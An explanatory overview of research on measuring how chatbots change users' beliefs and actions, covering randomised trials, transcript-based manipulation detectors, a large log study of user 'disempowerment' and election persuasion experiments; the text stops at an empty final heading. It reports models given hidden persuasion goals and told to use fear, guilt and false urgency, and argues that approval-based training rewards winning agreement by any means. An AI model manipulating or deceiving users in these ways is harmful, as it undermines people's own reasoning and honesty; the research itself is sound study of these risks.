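# Measuring whether a chatbot has influenced its user, and using that measurement to train it

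## What it means for a chatbot to influence someone

A chatbot influences its user when the conversation changes what that person believes, feels or does. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text by predicting how a passage continues. At least 700 million people a week used leading AI systems by early 2026, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of users regularly ask for personal advice. The company behind a chatbot can store and read these conversations, but the text doesn't show how they affected the user, so researchers have had to find other ways to measure that. The measurement also matters to developers because they could in principle use the measured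 effect as a target when training a chatbot.

To tell whether a chatbot influenced a user's decision, we need to know what the user would have done over the same period without the conversation. For example, a user who is unhappy at work might spend half an hour discussing with a chatbot whether to leave, then resign a month later. Even if the transcript contains advice to leave and she tells friends that the conversation settled it, that doesn't establish that the chatbot influenced her decision, because she might have resigned that month anyway. She might even have resigned two weeks sooner if the chatbot had not suggested saving some money first.

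### The missing comparison

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, builds this comparison into its definition. Presenting the work of her team there, Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, speaks of influence where an AI system convinces a person to take an action, hold a belief or feel something that they would not otherwise have taken, held or felt. The important word is "otherwise". "Convinces" is a little narrow, since a conversation can leave someone calmer or more anxious without convincing them of anything. For one person and one outcome, the definition comes to a subtraction:

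influence = Y(with) − Y(without)

Y stands for whatever the researcher measures, such as a rating from 0 to 100, or 1 if the user resigned within a month and 0 if not. The woman in the example resigned, so her Y(with) is 1. The influence is 1 if she would have stayed without the chatbot, and 0 if she would have resigned anyway. It is −1 for a user whom the chatbot talked out of resigning.

Nobody can observe the same person over the same month both with and without the chatbot. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and often cite Holland (1986) for it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference* explains that researchers can still estimate the average effect without knowing any single person's effect. It defines the average effect as the average outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the average outcome if nobody did. The usual method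 is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who talks to the chatbot, so that the two groups are alike, on average, in everything else.

An average effect doesn't show how many people a chatbot influenced. Suppose 200 unhappy employees are randomly split into two groups of 100, and only the first group talks to a chatbot. Later, 30 people in the first group and 20 in the second resign. Ignoring chance error, the average effect is 10 percentage points. The chatbot may have led 10 people to resign who would otherwise have stayed, and kept nobody from resigning. But the totals would be the same if it had led 30 people to resign and kept 20 others from resigning. So for any one of the 30 who resigned, the probability that the conversation made the difference could be anywhere from one third to one.

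Measuring influence also requires deciding what "without the chatbot" means. It could mean no conversation at all, a conversation about something else, a different chatbot, or a talk with a friend. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue against using the person's own earlier state as the baseline and attributing any change since then to the chatbot, because people change without anyone manipulating them. They favour an estimate of "natural shifts", the changes a person would have gone through in the system's absence, though they concede that what counts as absence is debatable.

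Luettgau and colleagues ran a trial close to the job example, and its results show how much the baseline matters. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the UK population, and assigned most of them to a 20-minute conversation about health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The control group talked to a chatbot about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. (In a breakdown by topic, the figure was 64.8% for careers and 73.0% for health.) Because the control group's advice concerned hobbies, the 16-point gap compares people's readiness to follow two different kinds of advice. Measuring how many people a chatbot causes to resign would require counting resignations in both groups.

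### What can change

A conversation can change a person's beliefs, confidence, behaviour, feelings and dependence on the chatbot, and any of these can change without the others. The woman may come to believe that her job is a dead end, or become surer of it if she already believed it. She may resign. She may feel relief or dread. She may also find that she no longer wants to make a decision of this kind without consulting the chatbot.

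A yes-or-no question ("should you leave?") misses changes in confidence, such as when someone goes from barely thinking they should leave to being certain of it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that the amount of detail in an AI answer and the confidence of its phrasing can affect both which side people take and how strongly they hold to it, so it recommends finer measures.

A chatbot's effect on what people believe may not predict its effect on what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which chatbots urged UK adults to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted about a neutral topic. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The versions of the chatbot that most increased support for a petition were not the ones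 that most increased signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. The strategy of supplying information about the issue changed attitudes the most and raised signing the least, though still by 16.2 points. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already had.

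Correlations estimated from only fifteen and eight data points are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship. Attitudes and actions also sometimes change together. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI did better than professional canvassers both at changing attitudes and at getting people to donate real money, although the researchers had given the donation chatbot a strategy chosen for that purpose. It seems safest to treat a change in opinion as weak evidence about action until someone has measured the action.

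People's behaviour can also change without their feelings changing. In the advice trial, most people reported acting on the chatbot's advice, but at the follow-up their well-being did not differ from that of people who had chatted about hobbies.

The split between feeling and dependence may be the most troubling of these. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and varied how strongly it behaved like a would-be friend. Over those weeks, people with the friendlier versions found them less engaging but felt sadder at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, so it may partly reflect the approaching loss of access to the chatbot.

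### Influence, persuasion, manipulation and deception

Whether a chatbot has influenced someone does not depend on how it brought the change about. Other terms in the field describe the means, and writers use them differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses influence as the broadest term, covering coercion, exploitation of a person's circumstances, and persuasion. Persuasion is any shaping of belief or action that the person could in theory resist. It can be rational, using relevant facts and sound reasons, or it can be manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief.

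In the job example, a chatbot persuades the woman rationally if it gives her accurate salaries at other firms. It manipulates her if it plays on her fear that colleagues will laugh at her, even if they do laugh. It deceives her if it invents a hiring boom. Manipulation can also use true statements. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions recent, real crashes to keep a traveller off a plane.

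Carroll and colleagues emphasize awareness. A person who knows that someone is trying to change their mind has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent, and coerced if they don't. Manipulation probably requires some covertness. They also find difficulties with requiring an incentive, intent or harm in a definition. Intent is especially hard to establish because there is no agreed test for whether a language model has planned an effect on its reader. Gausen's definition of deception does require intent, since it covers only cases where a model deliberately and strategically misinforms.

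A workable core definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. This is hard to apply to real conversations, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and shames the client's body in the same session. There is some evidence that reasons matter to users. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was bad. This is consistent with rational persuasion explaining part of the AI's influence, but it doesn't show how a user was influenced in any particular exchange.

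Manipulative text may fail to influence anyone, so how often a model produces such text (its propensity) and how much the text changes people (its efficacy) need separate measurements.

Good teaching also influences people. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what students believe. A large value of Y(with) − Y(without) is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing, and people disagree about which influence is acceptable.

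### How human ratings train a chatbot

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of human writing, including any manipulative writing in it. Developers then turn the model into a usable chatbot with further techniques, together called post-training. In its persuasion experiments, AISI found that post-training and prompting increased persuasiveness more than model size or personalisation did, and that the same techniques made the models less accurate.

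Reinforcement learning is one form of post-training. It treats the chatbot as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply given the conversation so far. The model writes a reply and receives a number called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more probable and low-reward replies less probable. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward r(x, y), where x is the conversation so far and y is the reply.

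In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read alternative replies and mark the one they prefer. Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. If raters shown two answers to the woman's question tend to prefer the warmer and more decisive one, the reward model learns to score warmth and decisiveness highly. Training then shifts the chatbot towards that style for every user with a similar problem.

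A rating of this kind records how a reply strikes a reader at the time. Raters don't wait to see whether the resignation was a good idea. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models for approval in brief, isolated interactions, although people then use them for long periods. Carroll and colleagues add that a system trained to win approval has an incentive to win it by any available means, and suggest that an authoritative tone may lead human raters to accept wrong answers. Training may never produce such behaviour, even with the incentive.

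A developer could use a measured change in the user as the reward instead of a rating, since the mathematics allows either. A resignation four weeks later would then have to count for or against each of the dozens of replies that came before it. Working out which replies contributed to it is a hard problem called credit assignment.

### Five ways of evaluating influence

Gausen lists five broad methods, in rising order of complexity and cost. They differ in whether they observe the model or the person.

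The simplest tests are refusal tests, in which a tester asks the model to influence someone in an unacceptable way and records whether it complies. These tests measure only the model's behavior. So does RealityTest, a benchmark that AISI released in June 2026 to check whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

In simulated conversations, software plays the user over many turns. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) scored 48,540 such conversations with ten models on 809 metrics, including measures of autonomy and emotional dependence. This method can reveal behaviour that emerges only after several exchanges, but it still observes only the model, because the conversation includes no person who could become dependent.

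In red teaming, human experts try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour. It also measures the model's behaviour rather than any change in the expert's beliefs. An expert trying to provoke the model is also a poor stand-in for a user who is worried about her job.

Usage monitoring analyses the logs of real conversations after a chatbot is released. The logs contain everything the model says, but they show the user only through what she types. Gausen describes usage monitoring as a way to track real-world behaviour, but it can only track behaviour that is evident in the chat. If a user quits her job and never mentions it, the logs do not record it. They also do not show what would have happened if she had not used the chatbot.

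Randomised trials observe the person directly and include a comparison group. Gausen calls them the gold standard, and her team has run them with nearly 100,000 participants. She says the first two methods remain the most common because evaluators can run them regularly. Influence is difficult to measure because the effect of a persuasive argument depends on who reads it, what they already thought, how long the exchange lasts and where it takes place.

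Randomized trials have limits too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of model, task and population. It also warns about contamination of the control group. Chatbots are so common that participants assigned to go without one may use one at home, which shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

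## What a conversation transcript shows about the user

Transcripts are good evidence of what the chatbot did, and some include remarks from users about being convinced. But readers have to infer what users came to believe without saying so. This limits the use of transcripts as a substitute for trials, which are much more expensive.

Suppose the chatbot warns the unhappy employee that people who stay in jobs like hers never get out. She types "ok, that makes sense" and closes the window. The developer can see this exchange but not what she thinks. She may have decided to resign, or she may have wanted to end the conversation politely and go to bed. To find out whether transcripts predict what users think, researchers have asked people for their views separately, before and after a conversation, and compared the answers with the text.

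### Manipulative wording and belief change

Google DeepMind ran a large test of this kind, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). Its nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Most participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while a control group read cards that favoured one side. Before and after, participants gave a number from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or the share of a sum they would put into a risky fund. Everyone then had a chance to act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

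The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one option. For one group, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and for another they instead told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A second language model searched the replies for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies to the first group and 8.8% of replies to the second. These figures cover only the public policy conversations, because the researchers had checked the second model's accuracy only in that domain.

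The instruction therefore more than tripled the share of replies containing a cue. If manipulative wording were a good guide to influence, the participants who received more of it should have changed more. In public policy, none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two groups, although both groups changed more than the people who read cards on three of them. Results in the other domains were more mixed. The explicit instruction led more people to strengthen their existing beliefs in finance and to reverse their beliefs in health, but it did not significantly change how many people reversed their view in finance or put money behind it.

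In this experiment, counting cues didn't reliably reveal which group had changed more, but the cues could still have an effect. A non-significant difference could be a small real one. The two instructions also differed in more than the number of cues they produced. A model that fills its replies with appeals to guilt and urgency may have less room for facts, so a loss of useful information could have offset any gain from the manipulation.

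Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether conversations containing a particular cue ended with more change. Change tended to be smaller when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt. It tended to be larger when the chatbot maligned other people or groups, and when it encouraged participants to distrust their environment. These correlations were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. With eight cues and four outcomes, there could be up to 32 correlations, and one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no cue had any effect. The researchers later revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

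Even a strong correlation would not show that fear appeals backfire. A model arguing for a position may turn to fear and guilt when a participant resists. The resistance would then explain both the emotional appeals and the participant's lack of change.

Counting cues is still worthwhile because a transcript is the right place to look for attempts to bypass someone's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues regard such an attempt as harmful whether or not it succeeds.

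A much smaller study also found little connection between rhetoric and effect. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked participants to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and had another model score each message for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. Among 32 people discussing standard debate topics, neither logic nor emotion had a clear relationship with belief change. Appeals to authority were associated with slightly less change, both in this group and in 750 debates from an earlier dataset. But with 32 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and a separate analysis of how beliefs changed over time found that people whose beliefs changed a lot had received more emotional messages.

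That analysis split 84 people, who had all talked to the same model with the same task, into two groups. In one, 44 people ended up about 4 points from where they began on a 100-point scale. In the other, 40 people moved about 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

### Forecasting the change from the text

Counting tactics in a transcript is crude, and a reader of the whole conversation might do better. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on PUPPET, a dataset of 1,035 conversations between GPT-4o and people in the US and UK.

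Participants picked a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to spend more time on a career or on quality of life. They rated a related statement on a scale from 0 to 100, such as "overworking can improve life outcomes." They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with the chatbot and rated the statement again. The study randomly varied whether the chatbot had a hidden incentive, whether that incentive was harmful or benign, and whether the chatbot could use the participant's personal profile.

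Shen and colleagues first ran four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which together gave nine scores per conversation. They compared each score with the size of the participant's change, ignoring its direction. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest was 0.137, for a rating of how persuasive the conversation was overall, which accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the size of the change between people.

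The chatbots were influencing people in these conversations. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move towards the harmful belief. But the detectors gave very little indication of which participants had moved far. Shen and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean the detectors are bad at finding manipulative language, which is a different task.

The researchers then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the participant's starting rating, and asked each model to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.137, because the forecasts had to match the direction of the change as well as its size, and the models had the participant's starting rating.

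The starting rating is informative even without a transcript. Someone who starts at 95 can rise by 5 points and fall by 95. Someone whose first answer happened to be higher than usual will tend to give a lower one next time, whatever the chatbot wrote. Shen and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without the participant's profile, but both versions included the starting rating, so the comparison doesn't show how much the conversation itself contributed. (The profile, which covered age, work, personality and moral values, made no consistent difference.)

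A useful benchmark is a forecaster who ignores the conversation and predicts no change for anyone. Their average error equals the average size of the changes in either direction, which was 15.7 points. Root-mean-square error, another common measure, is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. The changes had a standard deviation of 22.4 points, and Shen and colleagues' reported effect size implies an average change of about 3.3 points after increases and decreases offset each other. Predicting no change therefore gives a root-mean-square error of about √(22.4² + 3.3²), or 22.6.

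| Forecast, without the personal profile | Correlation with actual change | Root-mean-square error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change for anyone | none | about 22.6 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | 15.6 |

GPT-4o, the best of the four, reduced the root-mean-square error by about 12% and the average error by about 9% compared with the no-change guess. On average error, DeepSeek roughly tied with that guess. Gemini and Llama did slightly worse, and both overestimated how far people would move, which a forecast can do even if it correlates with the truth.

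Better calibration would not help much. At a correlation of 0.46, rescaling the forecasts cannot bring the root-mean-square error below 22.4 × √(1 − 0.46²), or 19.9 points, which GPT-4o had already reached. These are older models, and a newer one may make more accurate forecasts from the same conversations. On this evidence, a transcript and a starting rating together give some indication of which way a person moved, but an individual forecast will often be wrong by 15 or 20 points.

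### How much noisy answers could explain

An obvious objection is that the text may predict real belief change quite well and the ratings may be at fault. People don't place a slider in exactly the same spot twice, even when their view hasn't changed. This random error lowers any correlation with the ratings, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure A × reliability of measure B)

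Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. The change between two ratings tends to be less reliable than the ratings themselves, because subtracting one from the other removes the stable differences between people but keeps the error from both. If each rating has a reliability of 0.85, and the two are equally spread out and correlate at 0.70, the change has a reliability of (0.85 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.5.

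Those numbers are illustrative assumptions. The calculation also needs the detector's reliability, and 0.6 seems a reasonable guess. When two trained people scored 17 of the PUPPET conversations for manipulation, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the square root of their product is about 0.55. A detector that tracked real change perfectly would then show a correlation of only 0.55, and the observed 0.137 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.137 ÷ 0.55, or 0.25.

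Under these assumptions, noise explains about half of the gap between 0.137 and a perfect score. The corrected figure would still account for only about 6% of the variation in belief change, and the other eight scores would stay below 0.1. For 0.137 to reflect a strong true correlation of around 0.7, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.2. Four fifths of the variation in each measure would then be noise, which would probably make the ratings too unreliable to use.

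The formula fits this case imperfectly because it assumes that errors are random and unrelated to the true values. Ignoring the direction of a change breaks that assumption, since every random error then looks like change. The formula also doesn't correct for errors that shift everyone's answers in the same direction. Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questions may lead people to stick to their earlier answers, and that people asked how much they have changed may answer a different question instead. Noise probably makes the detectors look somewhat worse than they are, but it is unlikely to be hiding a good measure of influence.

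### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

These experiments all recruited participants and gave them topics or menus of questions. Real logs are much larger and cover what people actually bring to a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could "disempower" the user, meaning that it could lead her to believe something false, make value judgements that aren't really her own, or act against her values.

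The researchers could not observe users' values or what users did later, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion. If Claude confirms the employee's suspicion that her colleagues are conspiring against her, that is "reality distortion potential". If she lets Claude decide whether her manager is a good person, that is "value judgement distortion potential". If she hands over the whole decision and sends a resignation letter exactly as Claude wrote it, that is "action distortion potential".

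One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It graded reality distortion potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic rounds to 1 in 1,300. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, with milder forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software development.

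The exact rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues advise against treating them as precise. They found that over 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except severe cases. Small error rates can also distort the figures for rare categories. If the model wrongly graded one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that error alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two thirds of the figure for reality distortion. The differences between topics are probably too large for such errors to explain.

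They also searched for signs that the potential had become real, which they call actualised disempowerment. Some users expressed belief, such as "you've opened my eyes", and others expressed regret, such as "it wasn't me" after sending a message Claude had drafted. The model detected signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actualised action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). It detected no signs of actualised value judgement distortion.

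Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because many users who act on bad advice never come back to talk about it. The model also checked for these signs only in conversations it had already graded moderate or severe, so it would have missed users misled by ordinary-looking conversations. But some errors inflate the rates. In the most common pattern of reality distortion, users arrived with a belief, asked Claude to confirm it and then built on the answer. A user who writes "this makes so much sense" at the end of such a conversation may have held the belief all along.

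### Users liked many of the flagged conversations

The logs contain one direct signal from users, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues studied these ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

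Among the actualised cases, users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below-average ratings to those in which they seemed to have made a value judgement or taken an action that wasn't really theirs. This makes sense because the markers for the value judgement and action cases often included regret, while a person who has accepted a false belief usually doesn't know that it is false.

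A developer therefore cannot tell from a thumbs-up whether the influence was good for the user. It also doesn't show that users preferred the distortion itself, because each rating covered a whole conversation, people who rate conversations may differ from people who don't, and nobody saw an alternative reply to the same message. Sharma and colleagues also tested 360 artificial prompts written to invite disempowering replies. When they used a standard reward model to select the best of up to 32 candidate replies, disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common.

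The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. Newer models may have behaved differently, but users may also have become more willing to share personal problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

The study describes what Claude and its users wrote to each other, at a scale no trial has matched, but it does not estimate how the conversations affected anyone. The researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next, and they recommend interviews and randomised trials as next steps.

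### Counting stated changes of mind

Some people have suggested a simpler use of the logs. A developer could look for conversations in which a user starts with a clear opinion and ends by saying something like "OK, you've convinced me". It could then compare models by how often this happens, or by how many messages it takes. With hundreds of millions of users, even rare statements like this would provide a lot of data.

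In some online forum discussions, a "delta" marks a reply that changed the original poster's view. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) has language models predict these deltas from the text. The posters have written down an opinion, and others have replied to challenge it. Chatbot users seldom write down an opinion, and they have no standard way to report that they have changed their minds.

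Software can look for less explicit signs. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to compare consecutive messages from the same user and label the later one as closer to agreement with a motion, closer to disagreement, or unchanged. This could detect a change in someone who never admits to being convinced but starts arguing for the other side. It works best when people keep writing about the same question. Participants in that study also wrote out their opinion at the start and the end. Finding what caused a change is even harder. In *What makes you change your mind?* (2022), Karadzhov and Stafford tried to do this for group chats in which people solved a task together, and concluded that it was "not trivial".

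Such a count misses a large and unusual group of people, including the employee who reads the advice, says nothing and resigns, and anyone who changes their mind on the way home. It also misses users who never stated their original view, users who became more certain of what they already thought and so had no change to announce, and users who can't report a change because they haven't noticed it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* describes a way to study this last group. Its participants rated how much the AI had influenced them, and the researchers also measured how far their beliefs had moved.

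The count would also include some people who shouldn't be in it. Users sometimes agree with a chatbot out of politeness or to end an argument. Others may mean what they write but later change back, as the people with large early shifts partly did in the study by Moore and colleagues.

A chatbot's manner affects how people talk to it, so the share of persuaded users who announce that they changed their minds probably differs between chatbots. A count of announcements could therefore rank models incorrectly. Suppose model A changes the minds of 100 users in 1,000 and a tenth of them mention it, while model B changes the minds of 60 in 1,000 and a quarter of them mention it. The developer would count 10 announcements for A and 15 for B, and wrongly conclude that B was more persuasive. Randomly assigning users to the two models would not correct this, because B's users would still be more likely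 to announce a change.

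## Measuring belief and behaviour change by experiment

In a randomised trial, researchers ask everyone the same questions, so they also learn about people who change their minds without mentioning it in the chat. The comparison group's answers show how much people's views would have changed anyway.

Two large projects used this method. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could shift voters between candidates in three national elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared chatbots with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional fundraisers.

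### The steps of a trial

Researchers usually recruit from online panels that pay people to take part in studies. The results apply only to the kinds of people recruited, and researchers also try to keep out bots at this stage. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, removed anyone who finished an optional programming task in under seven seconds, because language models can do such a task easily and few humans attempt it.

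Participants then fill in a first questionnaire. In the US election experiment, they placed their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), rated how likely they were to vote, and wrote about the issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. These answers show how far each person's responses could still shift, and they make the later comparison much more precise.

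Next, software randomly assigns people to conditions. If people chose their own condition, those who were already wavering might be more eager to talk to the chatbot, and the researchers could mistake that wavering for the chatbot's effect. Random assignment can still produce uneven groups, so Lin and colleagues compared theirs on more than 20 characteristics and found them closely matched.

The conversation follows a set format so that participants have a similar amount of it. The US election experiment allowed three rounds. In the expert-persuader study, conversations about policy could run from two to ten rounds and typically took 14 minutes. That study also disabled copy and paste so that human persuaders couldn't use text from a chatbot.

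Participants then answer the same questions again. Some leave before this point, which can undo the benefit of random assignment if more people leave one condition than another. In the first two experiments of the expert-persuader study, 4% to 5% of participants dropped out, with fewer leaving the AI and control groups than the groups with human persuaders. The researchers recalculated the results under pessimistic assumptions about who had left, and the AI was still more persuasive.

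Some trials add a behavioural task, such as a chance to donate, because people can express an opinion without giving anything up. Researchers debrief participants last, since knowing the real aim could change their answers. In their debriefing, Lin and colleagues told US participants that the models had been instructed to persuade them, and pointed them to official election websites and reliable news.

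The result is the average final answer in the chatbot group minus the average in the comparison group, usually after adjusting for the first answers. The change from first to final answer within the chatbot group is not enough by itself to show the chatbot's effect. In the Polish election experiment, for example, people who began by saying they were 100% certain to vote could only stay at 100% or go down.

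### Choosing a comparison group

Suppose researchers test a chatbot that argues for resigning, and its users afterwards rate their agreement with "I should leave my job" at an average of 58 out of 100. The measured effect depends on which group they are compared with, as these invented figures show.

| Comparison group | Its average | Apparent effect | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|---|
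| No conversation | 50 | 8 | The whole session, including time spent thinking about work |
| Chat about an unrelated subject | 51 | 7 | Discussing the job, beyond the experience of chatting |
| Article making the same case | 54 | 4 | What a conversation adds to reading |
| Neutral chatbot on the same subject | 55 | 3 | What taking a side adds to a balanced discussion |
| Chatbot arguing for staying | 43 | 15 | The gap between two opposed persuaders |

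All five effects are correct, but they measure different things. Reporting in a headline that a chatbot "moved people by 15 points" would be badly misleading if the figure came from the last row, because the people who heard the case for resigning moved only about half that far.

The expert-persuader study used an unrelated chat as its control, while the Google DeepMind study of manipulative wording used static cards. A developer that wants to know whether a training change made its chatbot more influential needs to use the previous version of the chatbot as the control.

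### How many people a trial needs

People's answers vary for many reasons that have nothing to do with the chatbot, so a small trial can easily miss a real effect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16 × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and δ is the true difference between the groups. With this many people, a trial has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is √(2σ² ÷ n). δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time). Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which rounds to 16.

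Belief changes in the PUPPET conversations had a standard deviation of about 22 points. With that spread, a trial needs about 77 people per group (16 × 22² ÷ 10²) to detect a difference of 10 points, about 860 to detect 3 points, and about 7,700 to detect 1 point. Two versions of the same chatbot might differ by only 1 point.

The first questionnaire can greatly reduce the number of participants needed. In the US election experiment, a statistical model that included people's first answers accounted for 94% of the variation in their final ones. The reported standard error implies that the final answers had a standard deviation of about 42 points before the model's adjustment and about 10.5 points after it. Detecting the effect that Lin and colleagues found would have taken roughly 3,500 people per group without the first answers, but only about 215 with them. The experiment had more than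 1,100 per group.

The rule also assumes that every observation comes from a different person. The expert-persuader study analysed 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people, many of whom took part several times. Two conversations with one person provide less information than one conversation with each of two people, so the study's model allowed for differences between individual participants and between individual persuaders.

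### Candidate preference in three elections

Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk to a chatbot that supported either Harris or Trump in the 2024 presidential election. They also randomized whether the conversation was about policy or the candidates' personal qualities. The chatbot could search the internet before replying. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump on the 100-point scale than those who had talked to the pro-Harris one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7).

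The same comparison gave much larger gaps in the 2025 elections in Canada (10.0 points, between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre) and Poland (9.9 points, between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki). These two figures come from the 766 Canadians and 523 Poles whose chatbots used the standard persuasion instructions.

None of the three election experiments had a neutral control group. If the two chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each moved people by about half the gap, or roughly 1.5 points in the US and 5 in Canada and Poland.

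Stated voting intentions also changed. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney chatbot were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Carney's party than those who talked to the pro-Poilievre one. In the US, the corresponding difference was 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump.

A smaller experiment, with 501 people, tested persuasion on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs and did include a control chatbot. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot in favour of the proposal ended 14.8 points more supportive than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who talked to a chatbot against it ended 5.6 points less supportive than strong supporters in the control group. People without strong views talked to either the chatbot in favour or the one against, and these two groups ended 22.7 points apart. The result for strong opponents comes from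 only 99 people, and its confidence interval runs from 6 to 24 points.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* suggests, in its published peer review file, that the effect on the presidential race was so much smaller because Americans already knew a great deal about Trump, so more facts made less difference. One referee suspected that the design of the experiments might be partly responsible. The cause can't be settled because the countries differed in too many ways.

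Other versions of the chatbots in Canada and Poland had instructions not to use facts. This cut the gap from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland, while removing personalisation in Poland made no significant difference. The weaker results may reflect the loss of reasoned argument in general, not just the absence of facts, because the instructions also banned rational argument and critical thinking, and the same referee found them confusing.

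### Donations and expert persuaders

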